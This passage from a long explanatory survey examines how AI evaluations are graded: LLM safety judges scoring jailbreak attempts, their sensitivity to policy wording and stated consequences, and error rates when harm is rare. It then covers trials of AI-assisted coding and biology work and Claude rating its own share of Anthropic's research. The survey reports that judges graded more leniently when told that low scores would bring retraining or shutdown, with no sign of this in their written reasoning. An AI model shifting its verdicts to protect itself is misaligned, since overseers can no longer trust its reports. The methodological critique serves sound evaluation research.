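By the same arithmetic, the search for refusal phrases counted about 65% of the harmless responses as full successes. Its ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). This is probably because the attacks that were best at preventing refusals also tended to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues found that these attacks lowered GPT-4o's scores even on harmless multiple-choice questions. A grader that checks only for refusals therefore tends to give higher scores to attacks that produce worse answers.

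StrongREJECT still grades only the text. A specific and convincing answer can be wrong, so finding out whether it would help someone requires an experiment, like the laboratory trials in the next section.

Later studies confirm that the choice of grader can decide the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested one type of attack on three open models with 50 requests each. A keyword search counted 144 of the 150 attempts as successes, while Qwen3 30B, following StrongREJECT's instructions, counted 4. In a check of 50 responses from one of the three models, 31 only restated the request.

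For another type of attack, a fine-tuned classifier found no successes and the StrongREJECT-style judge found 56. Neither judge was consistently stricter, so adjusting for a single severity per judge, as in the Rasch model, could not reconcile their verdicts. Without human labels for these responses, we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

Evaluators who use the same rubric can still set different thresholds for harm. Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, while *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0. An answer with a 2 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores 0.375, so only the second study would count it as harmful.

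### Changing the policy or only its wording

A safety judge usually gets a written policy as its rubric. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges a policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They then changed the policy and kept the records the same. A good judge should change its verdicts when the policy's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does.

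To change a policy's meaning, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict version with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example by changing "must not" to "should avoid". To change only the wording, they rephrased sentences or moved exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each reworded policy kept the same scope, exceptions, burden of proof and so on. They also reran the original prompts to measure the judge's ordinary inconsistency, which they subtracted from the effect of the rewording.

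| Judge | Verdicts changed by the lenient policy | Extra changes from moving exceptions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8 |

The first four are inexpensive models of the kind developers use for bulk grading, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a frontier model. Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges clearly responded to the policy's meaning.

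It is less clear whether the judges changed the right number of verdicts. One of the two collections of agent records has separate human labels for a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differ for about 10% of the collection's records, but the researchers deliberately made such records half of their sample. If the 200 records in this test had the same mix as that sample, the human labels would differ for about half of them. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few, though the policies in the test may not match the annotators' standards exactly.

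Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". That seems overstated, because for the three judges clearly affected by moving the exceptions, the lenient policy had an effect about five to eight times as large. But a change of 6% to 9% is still serious when the policy's meaning stays the same. Across all the rewritten policies, between 2.9% and 7.4% of items crossed a pass mark, which could easily reverse a close comparison.

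GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts when the policy was reworded than when it was given the same prompt again. Weng and colleagues still call it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases where the policy's meaning had stayed the same. Given its inconsistency on identical prompts, most of those changes were probably random.

The results also depend on the starting policy. Of the four cheaper judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewording under the main policy and the most affected under a second one. An evaluator should therefore run this test with the policy the judge will use.

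### Judges that keep their own definition of safety

The lenient policy changed how serious a violation had to be, but not which subjects were sensitive. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested larger departures from what judges learn in training by giving 13 judges two altered definitions of safety. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even in a request for help.

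On 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the altered definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the standard definition from the prompt changed their accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. The judges were apparently applying a standard from their training, which happened to resemble the one in the prompt.

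The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with their training. When the definition made only ball sports unsafe, most judges classified sports-related items perfectly. But this definition also made harmful text "safe", and the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of it.

Alloula and colleagues then removed the word "safety" and had the judges sort the same items into categories called 1 and 2. The judges followed the altered definitions more than twice as well, though still not completely. Anyone with an unusual policy can easily make this change. For instance, a news organisation may need to allow descriptions of violence that a general chatbot should avoid. If the organisation tests a judge only on items where its policy and the usual one give the same verdict, the judge can look accurate even if it doesn't apply the organisation's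 policy.

### Telling judges what their verdicts will lead to

A judge may also respond to information unrelated to the policy. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 responses, ranging from plainly safe to openly harmful, and had three open models judge each one under four prompts, for 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. The other three each added a consequence: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

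A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 shifted the most. It judged 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses in one benchmark to be unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3% under the deployment prompt. Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter.

They report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency, depending on the judge and prompt, but a simple average over the two safety benchmarks in their detailed tables gives smaller shifts of 0.3 to 2.6 points. The judges tended to become more lenient, with the share of unsafe verdicts falling in 46 of the 72 comparisons in those tables, rising in 16 and staying the same in 10.

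Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. However, their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which a judge might well use when discussing harmful text, so a count of zero is surprising enough that the search itself needs checking.

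The simplest precaution is to leave consequences out of the prompt. If an evaluator adds them after calibrating the judge, the error rates measured during calibration may no longer apply.

### No single true label

These results make it harder to apply the usual correction, which uses measured error rates. Suppose people consider 100 of 1,000 outputs harmful under a strict policy and 60 under a lenient one. A judge that flags 80 is too lenient by the strict policy and too strict by the lenient one, so its bias is undefined until somebody chooses a policy. The right label may be clear after that, unlike in the toxicity example, where the labels were indeterminate. But a calibration set graded under one policy can't supply the error rates for another.

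The judge's error rates may also change with the kind of output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on outputs from models under attack, and finds that the judges did little better than chance on average. Judges that had performed well in ordinary tests did poorly on unusual outputs, and the difficulty of judging varied with the attack, the model and the subject. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

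The figures are pessimistic because, to save labour, people labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned model had already flagged. This excluded nearly all of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge correctly. As a result, the study can measure how often flagged outputs are harmless, but not how many harmful outputs the model missed. The labellers also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the information was wrong, whereas StrongREJECT is meant to measure usefulness. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from different definitions of harm.

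### When harm is rare

A safety judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it leaves unflagged. Suppose both are 95%, and 1% of a model's outputs are harmful. Of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are harmful, and the judge flags 950 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 harmless ones, or 4,950. In total it flags 5,900 outputs, or 5.9%, and about five in six of those flags are false.

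| Outputs that are harmful | Outputs that the judge flags | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 5% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 32% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

If a developer cut the rate of harmful outputs by nine-tenths, from 1% to 0.1%, the judge's figure would fall only from 5.9% to 5.1%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true 1% if the evaluator knows both error rates exactly. But if the evaluator assumes a specificity of 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 2.1%, and if they assume 94%, it is slightly below zero. Measuring specificity even to within one point takes about 1,800 human-labelled harmless outputs. Measuring sensitivity to within five points takes about 73 harmful outputs, and finding that many in a random sample would mean labelling about 7,300 outputs.

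Some evaluations collect many responses to each request and count the request as a failure if the judge flags any of them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this can multiply false positives. A judge with 95% specificity and independent errors would wrongly flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 99% of the time.

Measures of agreement also depend on how common harm is. The judge in the table has a kappa of 0.90 when half of the outputs are harmful but only 0.26 when 1% are. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of 0.86 with a human annotator on 185 responses. That is a good result, but the sample deliberately included extra unsafe responses, so we should expect a lower kappa on an ordinary mix of responses.

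Raw agreement has the opposite problem, since it can be high simply because one label dominates, as the first section noted. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two judges agree on 90.25% of 400 responses. Yet the first judge flagged 62 responses, and the second considers 26 of those safe. A judge that called everything safe would have agreed with the first one 84.5% of the time. In a small pilot in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with human labels about as often as a judge that always gave the same answer would have.

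A better use of human graders is to check flagged and unflagged outputs separately. In the example, people could grade a random 300 of the 5,900 flagged outputs and find about 48 that are harmful. They could then estimate that the judge caught harm in 0.95% of all outputs, plus or minus about 0.25 points. They could also grade 1,000 of the unflagged outputs and would probably find no harm, since the judge missed only 50 harmful outputs in 94,100. Finding none would show with 95% confidence that the judge missed harm in less than about 0.3% of all outputs.

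### What errors cost in a release decision

It is easier to discover that a judge overrates harm than that it underrates it, because people tend to read the outputs a judge flags. If five in six flags are false, anyone who reads a few dozen will notice. Missed harm is scattered among thousands of unflagged outputs that nobody has a reason to read.

A judge's confident errors can also all consist of passing harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, the decision model from the HealthBench section, on responses that people had labelled. Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses with at least 93% confidence, but never flagged a harmless one with that much confidence. Sending only its uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge would not correct those 30 mistakes.

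A second judge might not catch them either. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, also missed 15 of the 30 with high confidence. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would have shared about 3 misses. The researchers later used Jev's scores to train a model and had people audit 200 of its outputs. The audit found 10 harmful outputs that Jev had confidently passed, and none of the LLM judges they tried, including frontier models, caught more than one of these. Ten cases are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they give no reason to replace a human audit with a second LLM.

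Overrating harm can also delay a useful model, send engineers after problems that don't exist, and teach a model to refuse harmless requests if developers train it against the judge's verdicts. But a company can usually end a needless delay by checking more outputs, while it can't undo harm that has already happened.

If a wrongful release is k times as bad as a needless delay, the company should delay whenever the chance that the model exceeds the safety limit is above 1 / (k + 1). Suppose the limit is 1.5% harmful outputs, and an audit estimates 1.0% with a standard error of 0.4 points. The chance that the true rate is above the limit is then about 11%. The company should release the model if the two mistakes are equally bad, but delay if a wrongful release is nine times as bad, because 11% is just above the 10% threshold.

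This calculation covers only random error. If the 1.0% is an uncorrected figure from a judge that misses a third of harmful outputs, the true rate would already be 1.5%.

A limit on harmful output also means little unless it specifies the judge and the policy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety test that developers apply consistently across frontier models. Organisations use different judges, test different attacks and allow different numbers of attempts per request, so two companies could both promise to stay below 1.5% and still release models with very different rates of harm.

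## AI assistance in software and biology: ratings compared with measured outcomes

Evaluators check a safety judge against other people's judgements because they can't wait to see whether harm follows. Other ratings predict outcomes that evaluators can measure, such as the time a task takes or the result of a laboratory test. Comparing a rating with the outcome it should predict tests its criterion validity, a term from psychological testing. The outcome is called the criterion, and evaluators have to measure it separately from the rating. For example, a university can compare applicants' entrance-exam marks with their later degree results.

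Like rubric scores, ratings can rank outcomes correctly but get their level wrong. The outside check in METR's study of software maintainers was another human opinion. The ratings below are instead compared with working time, the pace of AI development or success in a laboratory.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

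| Source | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80.

The measured figure comes from a regression that allows for the difficulty of each task:

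log(time) = constant + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + noise

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time. The simple difference between the two groups was larger, at 34%, partly because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly longer.

The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. They could also tell where AI would be more useful. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. An evaluator who looked only at these patterns would have trusted the developers' estimates of the time AI saved, which were wrong by about 39 percentage points on average.

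The criterion was also imperfect, because the developers reported their own working times. But on the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown measured from the recordings was 25%, compared with 24% from the reports. The developers evidently knew how long a task had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe for a single task.

The recordings may help explain the mistake. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said the work felt easier, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, though others noticed no difference.

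The misjudgement is better established than the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, and it is somewhat wider under a method that also allows for differences between developers. But even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' estimate was 22 percentage points too optimistic. METR (2025) made the same distinction when explaining how it chose to present the result.

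### Later measurements

The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools used in large, mature projects that the developers knew very well. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI changed working time by an estimated −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers from the first trial and −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new developers.

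METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. Those are probably the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so the experiment probably understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people. And it is hard to tell how long a task takes when a developer runs several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but doesn't have a good estimate of how much.

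Self-reports are much easier to collect. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The same people estimated that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI leads people to do more of the tasks it is good at. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI might never have thought it worth building.

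METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

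Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from Epoch AI and has six levels. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

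A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic produced the ratings. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. A second Claude can catch some of the first one's errors, but the two may also make some of the same errors. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Neither report mentions people rating the same tasks for comparison.

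The share of tasks rated above a cutoff is very sensitive to the rater's leniency. Suppose Claude's contribution follows a bell curve across tasks, and a task counts as "led" above a certain point. If the rating model sets that point half a standard deviation too low, a true share of 13% becomes 26%. In February, the same error would have raised a true share of 0.2% to only 0.9%. A check on the February ratings could therefore have found almost nothing wrong, much as the judge on the Remote Labor Index agreed with people on older agents and then overrated newer ones. The rise is probably real, because only a very large change in leniency could produce all of it, but the 26% figure is less certain.

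For an independent check, outsiders would draw a random sample of tasks from the original records. They would need access to the work logs and should assign levels without seeing Claude's ratings. With 300 tasks, they could estimate the share that Claude leads to within about 5 percentage points. At least two people should rate some of the tasks, since raters can interpret "most of a task" and "close direction" differently. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of AI research tasks, which would help in comparing companies.

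Access is the main obstacle. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'. That access would be enough for the check described here, provided the evaluators can publish an unfavourable result.

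### A staff survey that could hardly show a risk

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from spring 2026, found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 1% would have had to give the same answer. The question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. METR also doubted, given its own trial, that employees could accurately judge AI's effect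 on their work.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the worrying answers can lower the estimated risk but not raise it, because nobody asks the other 11 whether their answers were too low. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a "no".

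METR expected Anthropic to respond with two corrections, disclosing the missing answer and stating that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements. It prepared a second version of its review on that basis, but still objected to the answer options, the wording and the sample size. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research. Anthropic could veto the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

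METR recommends that future surveys use neutral wording, include more respondents, and either offer an option such as "below 1%" or let people enter any percentage. These changes would make the answers more informative, but employees could still be wrong about the model.

### Leading more work and working faster

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. The index is such evidence, but it measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development.

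The two findings are compatible. Suppose the index's percentages are shares of the working time the tasks would take without AI. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time, the remaining 74% would still have to be done, so the work would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to save 24 of the remaining 74 points. Claude collaborates on about 64 of those points, so that work would have to take nearly 40% less time. METR's first trial shows that using AI doesn't automatically produce such savings. Experiments may also have to wait for computing power, even when the code is written quickly.

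The pace of development is therefore a useful criterion for the index, but it is hard to measure and also depends on many other things, such as hiring and new hardware. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say that no single measure tracks automation perfectly. They recommend tracking several indicators together, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how it divides its spending between people and computing. If Claude's share of the work kept rising while researchers spent as long as before on the same tasks, the index would be a poor guide to acceleration.

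### Written biology tests and laboratory work

In biology, researchers can directly test whether AI models with high scores help people do practical work. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, which raised concern that they might help novices acquire dangerous skills. But earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or were brief.

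*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger randomised trial, with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent assessors judged the results. Only 5.2% of the novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks.

These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −9 to +6 by the usual formula. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

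Individual tasks give more information because more people succeed at them. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a slight disadvantage, a moderate benefit or a large one. This makes the trial weak evidence that AI doesn't help, but good evidence against assuming that an AI with expert-level test scores will turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

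The written tests were not designed to predict a completion rate, so we can't calculate their bias as we can for the developers' estimates. They also leave out much of what the trial measured. In the trial, a novice had to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand over a long series of steps.

### Why there is no fixed conversion factor

We could use a trial like METR's to correct other people's estimates if they were biased by the same ratio as the developers in the trial. Those developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, and the true figure was 1.19, so we would multiply other estimates by 1.19 / 0.80, or 1.49. The median respondent in METR's survey claimed to be three times as fast, which means taking 0.33 times as long. Multiplying by 1.49 gives 0.50, or twice as fast.

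But we could equally well subtract the developers' 39-point error from the claimed saving. Aaving of 67% then becomes 28%, or only 1.4 times as fast. We can't tell which correction is right from one trial, because a single pair of averages can't distinguish an offset from a slope in the straight-line model. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The trial's interval for the measured time alone would put the multiplier anywhere between 1.28 and 1.74, so the first correction could give anything from 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast.

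The factor also changes as models improve. In METR's second experiment, the returning developers took 0.82 times as long with AI. If they had still believed the figure was 0.80, the factor would have fallen from 1.49 to about 1.03 in roughly a year, and correcting their estimates with the old factor would have turned a nearly accurate belief into a large error. The new figure is uncertain too, and the developers who agreed to return may not be typical. METR says the 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that collected both self-reports and experimental results on the same people and the same measure.

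Finally, the outcome may depend on things the rating was not meant to cover. In the first METR trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast duration. The difference was not statistically significant, but if some of that code added useful features, working time alone understates what they achieved. In the laboratory, a novice can fail for lack of manual practice even when all the model's answers are correct. Lowering the model's written score to match the novices' results would then make it a worse measure of the accuracy of the model's answers.
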